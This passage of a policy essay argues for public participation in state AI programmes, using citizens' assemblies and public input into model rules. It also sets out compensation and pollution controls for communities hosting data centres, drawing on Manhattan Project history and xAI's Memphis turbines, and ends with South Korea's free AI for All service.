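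Dahl's last argument is that guardians would hold power permanently, whereas a democracy can take back the authority it delegates to officials. The people's only remedy against guardians would be revolution, and a state with AI soldiers and administrators might make even that impossible. The experts in a state AI programme may also own stock in its contractors, and so have a personal interest in what the system costs and who buys it.

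Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that some people have more of the virtues and skills that governing takes. That is surely true, but it helps a programme only if somebody can identify those people and remove them if they govern badly. Dahl thought nobody had found a satisfactory way to do either. A superintelligent guardian might know more than any specialist, but people would still need a way to remove it.

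Dahl's reply has a large gap. It shows that experts have no special right to set the aims, but not that voters manage to set them in practice. Dahl recognized this problem in a 1953 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), where he called it a plain fact that democratic politics did not work well for decisions about atomic energy. A government that accepts his argument still has to build institutions through which ordinary people can decide.

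### Which decisions belong to experts

Gilley sees a trade-off between democratic and technocratic decision-making, and wants to keep each method from taking over decisions that belong to the other. A decision is partly about values if two experts who agreed on every fact and forecast could still disagree about what to do.

| Decision | Kind | What experts can settle | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
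| Can a foreign state steal the model weights? | Technical | How well the defences withstand attack | Checking that the testers are independent |
| Does the system understand a minority language? | Technical | Its error rate with native speakers | Almost nothing |
| Who gets compute first in a shortage? | Value | How much each user needs | Whether patients, soldiers or firms come first |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | Mixed | How likely each harm is, and how large | How much risk to take, and who may bear it |
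| How secret should the project be? | Mixed | Which facts would help a thief | How much public scrutiny to give up |

The board of technical experts in Hastings-Woodhouse's design suits the technical decisions and the expert part of the mixed ones. But experts have a reason to call a decision technical, because then they get to make it, and politicians may agree in order to avoid the blame. The founding law should therefore list the main value decisions and mixed decisions. It should also let an affected group appeal to the outside assessor if it thinks a decision has been mislabeled.

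### Where expert advice ends in a release decision

Suppose engineers estimate that a project's model would save 20 lives a month by helping understaffed clinics. They also think that releasing it to everyone now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Six more months of work would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000.

Releasing the model now would cause 100 deaths on average, compared with 20 after the delay. Those 80 extra deaths are outweighed by the 120 patients it would save in the meantime, a net gain of 40 lives. But this result depends on the risk estimates. If both risks were twice as high, releasing now would cause 160 more deaths on average than waiting, a net loss of 40 lives. The engineers should report this range, and say that release stops being better when its risk exceeds about 1 in 670.

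The engineers' estimates don't settle whether a small chance of 100,000 deaths is worse than the near-certain loss of 120 people. Someone who follows the maximin rule would delay the release, because that rule compares options by their worst outcomes. The calculation also treats everyone alike, although the clinic patients may be poorer than average and an attack might kill people abroad who would get nothing from the release. Engineers may have strong views on these questions, but they have no more authority to decide them than the patients do.

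People who know the clinics can also suggest better options. A nurse might propose releasing the model to clinics now and to everyone else later. If the engineers put the total risk of that plan at 1 in 4,000, it would cause 25 deaths on average, only five more than the delay, and still save the 120 patients. It would be better than the delay even if all the risks were ten times higher. The people deciding should see each option described in both lives saved and lives lost, since the flu experiment suggests that either description alone could sway them.

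### Seats on the board

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but said it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Governments and companies have since tried several mechanisms, and others could be adapted from older institutions.

Reserved board seats are the simplest option. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill includes seats for labour and privacy. Members in these seats see the papers early and can ask awkward questions, but the rest of the board can usually outvote them. In large German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders in effect choose the chair, who can break a tie. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews the evidence and finds that such arrangements have small effects on wages and firm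 performance.

A reserved seat would protect a disadvantaged group better if it came with a veto over a short list of decisions, such as ending the group's access to the system. The group should choose the member and be able to replace her, because the programme would tend to pick somebody agreeable.

### Citizens' assemblies

The organisers of an assembly choose ordinary people by lottery and give them time to study an issue. Spada and Peixoto trace the idea to Dahl, who imagined a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens deliberating on one issue for perhaps a year. Actual assemblies are usually smaller and quicker. For example, about 150 EU citizens spent three months considering how to strengthen democracy and made 23 recommendations in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026).

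What happens to a citizens' assembly's recommendations depends on who has to respond to them. In Ireland, 64 per cent of a 99-member assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without requiring a reason. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum, with 66 per cent in favour. France's climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals, and the government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

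A lottery can also give small groups few seats or none. If a group makes up one in 200 of the population, a random assembly of 150 has a 47 per cent chance of including none of its members. Even Dahl's assembly of a thousand would include only about five. Low numbers matter because, as Bardhi and Bobkova argue, citizens bring evidence about how a policy would affect people like them. Organisers should therefore choose extra members from the groups that the distributional assessment lists as losers. They should also publish those members' views separately, so that the majority's report doesn't obscure them.

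People abroad need a different forum, as *The arsenal and the ballot box* argues in the case of nuclear weapons. No single state can govern those weapons democratically, because their use would affect people who have no vote there. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of development. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and frontier labs. They doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. But states could ignore the assembly's advice unless a treaty prevented them.

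### Public input into rules

Organisers can reach more people by asking them directly what rules they want. In May 2026, California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident and asked what they wanted from AI policy. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the themes with the most support were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. One participant asked for bias tests before companies release a model.

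The governor's office says the results will help guide policy, which leaves it free to choose the ones it likes. An open invitation also favours people with spare time, confidence and a good internet connection. The themes are useful evidence of what concerned the people who took part, but the state would need a representative sample to know what poor Californians want.

In Collective Constitutional AI, an early trial from 2023, public input changed a model. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution" and trained a small model to follow it. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on impartiality and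 on helping disabled users. This model did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

So non-experts can write usable rules without making a model less capable. But the researchers left out statements on which the participants' opinion groups disagreed, including whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. That is a sensible way to find shared rules for a chatbot, but in a state programme it would leave out many questions about distribution, because people disagree about them.

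In a larger exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge a model's answers, compared their judgements with its published rules and changed some of the rules. The company still decided which changes to make. A state could go further by requiring the programme to adopt the public's rule or explain to the legislature why it hadn't.

### Research budgets and funded advocates

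The Human Genome Project mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their genome budgets for research into ethical, legal and social issues. Scholars used some of this money to study how insurers and employers might use genetic tests against people.

The scholars had no power over the project or the law. Congress didn't pass the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act until 2008, five years after the project ended, and the act doesn't cover life insurance. With the same share of its budget, a $100 billion AI programme would spend $3 billion to $5 billion on such research. That would produce much knowledge, but people could lose their jobs years before anybody acted on it.

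Part of the money should therefore go to advocates who work for the affected groups and can hire their own engineers. Canada tried something similar in the 1970s, when the judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, where many Indigenous people lived. The inquiry funded Indigenous and environmental groups so they could hire experts and question the companies' witnesses. Berger also held hearings in 35 communities. In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay so the government could settle Indigenous land claims first, and the government didn't approve the pipeline.

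Good technical staff would be expensive, but not by the standards of a state AI programme. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $100 million a year would pay for about 78 people. They would also need compute. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Setting aside 2,000 of these, or 0.01 per cent, would let the advocates test smaller models, though not train a frontier one, and let more people learn the craft. The law should fix the advocates' budget so that the programme can't cut it to punish them.

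### Representatives with security clearance

Some decisions depend on facts that a government can't safely publish. British courts deal with a similar problem by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can see secret evidence against someone and challenge it on her behalf. But once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with her without permission, so they can't ask whether she has an innocent explanation.

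A state AI programme could give security clearance in the same way to a few representatives of tenants, disabled people or low-paid workers, with technical staff to help them. The representatives should consult their groups at length before they see anything secret, because consultation will be harder afterwards. The programme would also need to relax the usual clearance rule about debts, or it would exclude many of the people it wanted to hear from.

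An assembly suits broad questions such as who should come first in a shortage, while an advocate can spend months on one group's problem. Cleared representatives are worth the trouble only where the facts really are secret. The legislature should still make the final decision on value questions and answer to voters for it.

### Diverse hiring and representation

A programme can hire people from many backgrounds without representing those groups in its decisions. A blind engineer may notice that a system doesn't work with a screen reader. But blind people didn't choose her, can't dismiss her, and may disagree with her about what the programme should do. If she receives $1.5 million a year in stock, she also no longer shares the financial interests of most disabled people.

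*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, gives some of the best evidence on hiring. About 400 AI engineers each built a system to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers tested the predictions for bias. Women and minority engineers wrote code no less biased than other engineers' code. Better training data made much more difference than the engineers' demographics. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate.

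Hiring widely can therefore make a technical team better at its work and give more people access to well-paid jobs, but a government shouldn't expect it to remove bias by itself. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) lists a strategy for developing people's skills among the basic tasks of AI governance. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes, so an American project would need other methods, such as paid training places in poor regions.

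The evidence that representation changes decisions comes from village councils in India, not from AI projects. India reserved the leadership of a third of these councils for women, and in some states officials chose those councils at random. Chattopadhyay and Duflo's *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Councils led by women invested more in what women had asked for, particularly drinking water. Because these women ran their councils, the result supports giving disadvantaged groups real authority more strongly than it supports giving them a single seat on an advisory panel.

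### Delay, leaks, tokenism and capture

Consultation takes time, and a government in a race will be reluctant to spend three months on it. It can avoid much of the delay if the assembly already exists and starts work when training starts, instead of when the model is ready. In an emergency, technical staff should be able to stop something dangerous without asking anybody, but they should expand the system's use only after consultation.

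Leaks are also a danger, but people can discuss whether hospitals should come before the army without seeing the model's design. The experts themselves may be a bigger risk. The article in 华尔街见闻 describes job interviews as the most common way technical details leak between Chinese labs. Secrecy also harms people. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that secrecy helped officials expose thousands of civilians to radiation during French nuclear tests in Polynesia.

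Tokenism is harder to prevent. Democracy Journal describes a "deliberative poll", in which a representative group of about 500 people study proposals and question experts. In the poll it covers, the participants didn't vote at the end, because no political authority was waiting for their judgement. Such an event may teach participants a lot, but it gives them no influence. A government can avoid this by promising in law to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, before it makes the decision.

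Experts can also capture a panel without meaning to. Equality by Lot's *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes an organiser, O'Malley, who had found in an experiment that a citizens' jury tended to follow the experts when they agreed. Later, the experts at Ireland's Convention on the Constitution all favoured keeping the electoral system, and O'Malley thought the convention debated the system's flaws too little as a result. The danger is greater in AI, where rival labs invest in one another and hire from the same small pool. The affected groups should choose some of the experts, and all the experts should disclose their shares and past employers.

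### Signs that consultation changed nothing

A consultation can honestly confirm a good plan, so no single sign is conclusive. Several together should make an observer suspicious:

- The government signed the main contract or announced the release date before the participants first met.
- Organisers asked how to explain the plan to the public, but never whether to change it.
- Participants heard only from experts whom the programme had chosen.
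- The government accepted only proposals that cost nothing or that it had already adopted.
- Nobody explained in writing why officials had rejected the rest.
- The official summary leaves out objections that the affected groups' own advocates published.
- No budget, date or rule differs between the draft and the final plan.

The last sign is the easiest to check, provided the government publishes the draft before the consultation begins.

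## Protect the places that host the programme

Of the people who lose out, a data centre's neighbours are the easiest to identify, because a government knows where they live as soon as it picks the site. But they may hear about the plan too late to change it. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that an alderman in Southaven, Mississippi, signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the public learned that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was expanding there. He couldn't discuss the project with his constituents until the announcement.

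### What a large site takes and gives

An AI data centre needs a lot of land near high-capacity power lines, and it runs day and night. Its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Evaporative cooling uses water to remove that heat, and other cooling systems usually use more electricity. A grid connection can take years, so some developers run gas turbines nearby in the meantime. The turbines are noisy and emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles.

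In return for noise and pollution, the area gets mostly tax revenue, along with some work. Southaven's mayor expected xAI's expansion, worth more than $20 billion, to bring about $60 million in revenue for the city, county and schools, and more than 100 jobs. That is up to $200 million of investment per job, not counting temporary construction work. The pollution may also drift to places that get none of the revenue.

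### Families the Manhattan Project removed

The Manhattan Project chose its sites in secret, so residents had no chance to bargain. In late 1942 the army began taking about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Around 3,000 people had to leave, some with only two or three weeks' notice. In 1943 the army removed about 1,500 people from farming towns around Hanford, Washington, where it planned to make plutonium. The Wanapum people also lost access to land and fishing sites there on the Columbia River. The army paid landowners for their land, but tenant farmers had none to sell.

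At Los Alamos, New Mexico, the army took over a boys' school and the land of Hispanic homesteaders. The homesteaders' families later sued, arguing that the government had paid white owners far more per acre. Congress set up a $10 million fund for them in 2004, about 60 years after they lost the land.

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project exploded the first nuclear bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Beforehand, the army did not warn or evacuate the families living within about 20 kilometres. Afterwards, it said that an ammunition store had exploded by accident. Fallout landed on the families' crops and on the roofs from which they collected drinking water.

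### Compensation from 1990 to 2026

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which set up the uranium miners' scheme, also compensates people exposed to nuclear tests without requiring them to go to court. Claimants must show that they lived in a listed area or did listed work during certain years and later developed a listed illness, but they don't have to prove that radiation caused it. People downwind of the Nevada tests received $50,000, and test participants received up to $75,000. By July 2025 officials had approved 27,310 claims from downwinders and denied 5,310, according to the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 02/26/2026* (2026).

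The Act didn't cover the people around Trinity until 2025 (Axios, *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later*, 2025). It lapsed in June 2024, which shut out new claimants for a year. The law that revived it on 4 July 2025 raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and extended their eligibility to New Mexico, Idaho, all of Utah and another Arizona county. It also covers uranium workers up to 1990 and people who lived near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska (*Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*). After inflation, the new payment is worth less than the original $50,000, which in 1990 was worth about $120,000 in 2025 money.

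By 17 November 2026, people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the wider rules and officials had approved more than 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). The deadline for new claims is 31 December 2027, although radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure. The Act still excludes people downwind of Hanford, which released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington, and some of them spent about 25 years in court. It also excludes Guam, whose delegate introduced another expansion bill in August 2026, according to Obee's *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (2026).

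### Gas turbines around Memphis

xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, owns its Colossus data centres. But the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the Justice Department has defended the project in court on grounds of national security. Colossus therefore shows how a state can become a party to local harm simply by being a customer.

xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 in South Memphis, a few kilometres from Boxtown, a long-established Black neighbourhood. To avoid waiting for the grid, the company brought in portable gas turbines. A county policy let generators run without a permit if they stayed in one place for no more than 364 days (*Musk Mucking Up Memphis*). By spring 2025 the site had 35 turbines without the usual pollution controls, in an area that already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma (Wittenberg 2025, *'How come I can't breathe?'*). In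 July 2025, after environmental lawyers threatened to sue, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

The evidence of pollution from Colossus 1 is mixed. University of Memphis researchers estimated that the turbines would raise fine-particle levels by about 1 per cent, and satellite data showed no significant change (Batbaatar and colleagues, in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*). But their model used emissions that the company reported, and the independent check on the ground lasted two days. An analysis that TIME requested from the University of Tennessee found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3 per cent, but peak levels had risen by 79 per cent beside the data centre and 9 per cent in Boxtown.

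The evidence on Colossus 2 is much stronger. That data centre is in Memphis, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven. By July 2026 it had 69 temporary turbines with a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that can remove about 90 per cent of nitrogen oxides. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings from April to July 2026 with those from the same days and hours in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines had risen by about half, the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase shifted with the wind and grew as turbines were added.

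About 116,000 people live in the resulting hotspot. Of these, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent live below the poverty line, compared with 33 and 10 per cent in the Mississippi county that hosts the turbines. Two-thirds live in Tennessee and had no vote in the state that allowed the plant.

Nobody knows exactly how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues estimate 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, based on the list of turbines, their running time and standard emission rates, and gas deliveries to the site support a figure of that size. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimate 870 kilograms an hour from satellite readings, about 19 times what they would expect from the permit for the permanent plant. They reached 870 by multiplying an initial estimate of 489 by 1.78, because their method read too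 low at seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. The permanent plant must have such monitors, but the temporary fleet doesn't, so the people breathing the exhaust have to rely on estimates that differ by a factor of four.

At the lower rate, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, more than 80 per cent of them outside Mississippi. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the fleet would cause about 18 a year at the higher rate. Both figures leave out childhood asthma and the effects of ozone.

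### xAI's defence and the court case

In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. xAI says it relied on this. It also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The company did not ask Memphis for the property-tax reductions that the city often gives large employers. Jerome, the alderman who signed the nondisclosure agreement, has said that xAI did nothing illegal.

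The civil-rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Mississippi. It wants the court to order pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The Justice Department argued that cutting off the data centre's power would threaten national security, and filed a claim against the NAACP asking the court to declare that the government could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

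On 19 October the court refused the department's request to dismiss the case. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the regulator's view did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). In a separate case over noise, xAI and SpaceX have asked a court to dismiss several of the residents' claims.

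Meanwhile, the turbines are still allowed to run. Mississippi's timetable for removing them depends mainly on when each one arrived, so permission for all the turbines with SCR, which are the cleanest, ends in December 2026, while most of the others may stay until some time between March and July 2027.

### What governments require on their own sites

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky. Using land the government already owns avoids taking anybody's home. But people near Oak Ridge and Paducah became eligible that same month for compensation for Manhattan Project waste, and they have good reason to want independent monitoring.

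In January 2025 President Biden issued an order setting conditions for data centres on federal land. Developers were to pay for their own power infrastructure, and agencies were to prefer places without persistently bad air or above-average cancer risk from air pollution. President Trump revoked the order that July and told agencies to issue permits faster. In March 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" their power and pay for grid upgrades. xAI signed the pledge, but nobody can enforce it.

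Britain's AI Growth Zones offer developers faster planning decisions and grid connections. The first is at Culham, on land belonging to the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In November 2025 the government promised each zone £5 million for local skills and AI adoption. It also announced electricity discounts in Scotland and northern England, worth up to £80 million a year to a 500-megawatt data centre. The government justifies the discounts by saying that these areas often have more wind power than the grid can carry. Still, the data centre's operator could receive 16 times as much every year as the zone gets for its residents.

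### Choose a site by counting all the harm

A government should start by excluding sites where people already breathe badly polluted air, unless the programme can run there without adding to the pollution. It should also count harm on both sides of a border and over the whole life of the equipment. Qiang and colleagues find that over 30 years, the health benefits of SCR on a new turbine are worth about 1.5 times its cost. If Mississippi counted only its own residents, the benefits would be worth less than 0.3 times the cost. Over a single year, they are worth about 0.18 times the cost, even counting residents of every state. Therefore, if officials at each site counted only the turbine's temporary stay there, they would all reject SCR.

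Developers can afford pollution controls. Removing 1,700 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year with SCR would cost roughly $24 million a year if the turbines were new, whereas a gigawatt data centre can earn more than $10 billion. Developers will object that controls slow them down, and waiting for equipment could be more of a problem than the cost, although seven of the first eight turbines in Southaven already had SCR. A regulator should also treat a group of turbines as one power plant, even if they sit on separate trailers.

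### Measure before construction starts

Residents can't show what a project changed unless someone took measurements before it began. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven turbines, put up her own air monitors. Over four months, fine particles exceeded the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but she couldn't tell from her readings how much came from the plant. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that had recently been active was 25 kilometres away.

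The programme should therefore pay for at least a year of measurements before construction, to cover every season, and for monitors in the chimneys afterwards. An independent body should publish the readings as they come in. Residents should help decide where the monitors go and what to measure, as residents did in a Philadelphia project, where they named benzene as their main concern (*THRIVEair*). Noise should be measured in the same way, since one report found that low-frequency noise from the Southaven plant could be 4 to 16 times as loud as a quiet suburb's usual background noise.

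### Give data centres their own electricity tariff

Suppose a utility's network costs $300 million a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so they pay 3 cents per kWh for the network. A data centre that will use another 5 billion kWh needs a network upgrade costing $100 million a year. One household has an income of $16,000 and uses 8,000 kWh a year, and another has an income of $160,000 and uses 16,000 kWh.

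| What happens | Network charge per kWh | Yearly change, $16,000 household | Yearly change, $160,000 household |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre comes and pays the normal charge | 2.67 cents | −$27 (0.17% of income) | −$53 (0.03%) |
| The utility builds the upgrade but the data centre never comes | 4 cents | +$80 (0.5%) | +$160 (0.1%) |
| The data centre must pay for the upgrade whether or not it comes | 3 cents or less | No increase | No increase |

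In the second case, the poorer household pays half as much extra as the richer one, but five times as large a share of its income. A data centre can also lower bills, as in the first case, by helping to pay for a network that already exists. But if the upgrade cost more than $150 million a year, bills would rise even if the data centre came.

The evidence on actual bills is mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, American states where demand for electricity grew faster tended to have smaller price rises. But new demand can raise the price of power itself when power stations are scarce. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states, blamed existing and expected data centres for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers had to pay to reserve generating capacity for 2025–26. The pattern from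 2019 to 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many data centres arrive at once.

Ohio regulators approved a separate tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, large new data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Connection requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. A state programme should accept the same terms and also pay for new generation, because a network tariff alone doesn't stop the price of power from rising.

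### Make promises that residents can enforce

xAI promised Memphis an $80 million plant to recycle water (Fortune, 2025). The city never got a binding agreement, and construction stopped with the plant partly built. The head of a local water group told the council that finishing it would cost another $100 million. The city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

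A community benefits agreement turns such promises into a contract, usually between a developer and local groups. In 2001, for example, the developer of a Los Angeles entertainment district agreed with a coalition of residents and unions on local hiring, affordable housing and parks. An agreement for an AI site should set dates and penalties, bind any later owner, and let residents' groups enforce it in court themselves. The developer should also deposit money in advance. If Memphis had held $100 million from xAI, it could have finished the water plant without anyone's approval.

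Memphis has passed an ordinance that sends a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects within five miles of two of the company's sites. This is firmer than a promise, but a later council could repeal it, and the people of Southaven get nothing from it. Residents have the most leverage before the government issues a permit, so it should wait until they have signed an agreement with the developer. It should also pay for their lawyers and ban nondisclosure agreements about power, water and emissions. If talks fail, an independent arbitrator could set the terms, so that one group can't block a project forever by refusing to sign.

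### Track people's health and pay without proof of cause

Health surveillance should start with records from before the site opens and follow people who move away. It can detect a rise in common illnesses such as asthma, but it probably couldn't detect 4.4 extra deaths a year, because they would be spread over many states. A finding of "no detectable increase" therefore wouldn't prove that nobody had died.

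Even a clear rise in asthma wouldn't show which patients the site had harmed. Suppose 1,000 people in an area would have developed asthma anyway and the site's pollution adds 100 cases. Each of the 1,100 patients then has about a 9 per cent chance of being one of those 100. A court that asks whether pollution was more likely than not the cause would reject all 1,100 claims, including those of the 100 people the site had harmed.

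The radiation Act avoids this by paying everyone who meets the conditions. That is expensive if most cases have other causes. At $55,000 each, the 1,100 patients would receive $60.5 million for 100 cases of harm. A government could instead divide the $5.5 million for those 100 cases among all the patients, giving them $5,000 each. The total would then match the harm, but the people whom the site made ill would receive too little. Full payment makes more sense for rare and serious illnesses. For common ones, free treatment for everyone affected may be better than small cheques.

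The programme should pay into the compensation fund from its first day. Its founding law should raise payments as prices rise, set no final date for claims, and define the eligible area by measured pollution instead of state borders. Otherwise people who fall ill decades later will have to ask a future legislature for help, as the families around Trinity did.

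## Guarantee people access to the system

People who live beside a data centre can fairly ask whether they will be able to use the AI it runs. Even if the government says yes, their access may be much more limited than other people's. A tenant facing eviction, for example, might get a free chatbot that helps her write to the court, while her landlord's lawyers run a hundred copies of a much stronger model overnight to search old judgments.

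To match them, the tenant would need more than a chatbot. Access to the strongest model would give her advice as good as theirs. A share of compute would let her, or more likely a tenants' union, run many copies at once or adapt a model to housing law. She would also need skill or support, such as an advice worker who notices that the chatbot has the deadline wrong. A law that promises only "access to AI" lets the government provide the cheapest option, which will usually be the chatbot.

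### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea has gone further than any other large country towards giving everybody a chatbot. Its AI for All programme opens on 15 December 2026 (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026), so as of early December nobody knows who will use it. One of its aims is to narrow the gap in AI use, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*.

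In August the science ministry chose three consortiums from six applicants to provide the service. They are led by the telecom operators SK Telecom and KT, and by Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. Naver, the largest mobile platform, stayed out. Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, reports that Naver was worried about the tight timetable and having to use other companies' models.

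That obligation is part of a rule on domestic models. According to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, each service must use Korean models for at least 50 per cent of its work, and Korean models from other companies for at least 30 per cent. It may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones can't easily provide, such as very hard reasoning. Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, put the planned Korean share at 80 per cent, which matches these figures if the 30 per cent is added to the 50.

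The rule protects Koreans if foreign companies raise prices or restrict use, which Kim and Han mention as one of the government's reasons. But it also means that people who can't afford a foreign subscription get whatever quality Korean companies have reached. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says this is almost 90 per cent of the quality of some foreign paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). That is a single overall figure, and the gap could be much larger on hard tasks.

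The three services differ mainly in how people reach them. Anyone can call or text SK Telecom's service on a set number without installing an app, which the company hopes will help older people and others who struggle with apps (최 and 윤, 2026, *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*). KT's service will also work on television, and Kakao's works inside its messaging app. The phone and text service may be the best part of the programme for disadvantaged groups, because a blind person can talk to it and a deaf person can text it. But a caller can't see a form before the system sends it, so the system should read her answers back and wait for her to agree. The companies also need to test it with people who have strong dialects or speech impairments.

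The planned public-service agent could help poor people more than the chatbot, because an AI agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to 안, it should find public services that suit the user, tell her about them before she asks, check whether she qualifies, and apply for her. Many people miss out on benefits they are entitled to because they have never heard of them or can't manage the forms, so a reliable agent could raise their incomes without any change to the benefits.

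The version that opens in December will do less than this. The Korea Herald reports that it will include some agent functions connected to government systems, but 최 and 윤 expect it to be mostly a chatbot at first, with guidance on benefits to follow in 2027. Public bodies plan 31 AI services in 2026 and 15 more in 2027, including tax advice and electronic certificates, according to *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (김, 2026). The test version was due in September but began as a closed trial on 16 October. *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026) describes the three companies' plans for it.

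### What 250 billion won buys

The government has budgeted 250 billion won (about $168 million) for AI for All in 2027. Of this, roughly 170 billion won is for leasing about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, 30 billion won is for the consortia, and 50 billion won is for connecting agents that other companies develop (Han and Shin, 2026, *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*). In 2026, the consortia have to share 512 B200 chips.

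Each consortium aims to have 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If all three succeed and nobody uses more than one service, 15 million people will use AI for All.

| If the budget covers | People | Won per person in 2027 | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident | 51 million | 4,900 | 3.30 |
| Users, if all three consortia reach their targets | 15 million | 16,700 | 11 |
| Users, if the three reach only 5 million between them | 5 million | 50,000 | 34 |

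A $20-a-month private subscription would cost about 360,000 won a year, so even 50,000 won would pay for less than two months. Most people use much less than a subscription allows, though. The companies must also match the government's chips with their own money, according to The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026).

A ministry official told 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, that 2,000 chips could serve about 10 million people a day. That is 5,000 people per chip, so each person gets about 17 seconds of one chip's time a day. If a chip serving many people at once can produce 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), each person could have about 35,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for conversation. But an agent that needed a million tokens to work through a complicated benefits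 appeal would use 500 seconds of chip time, or 29 people's daily share.

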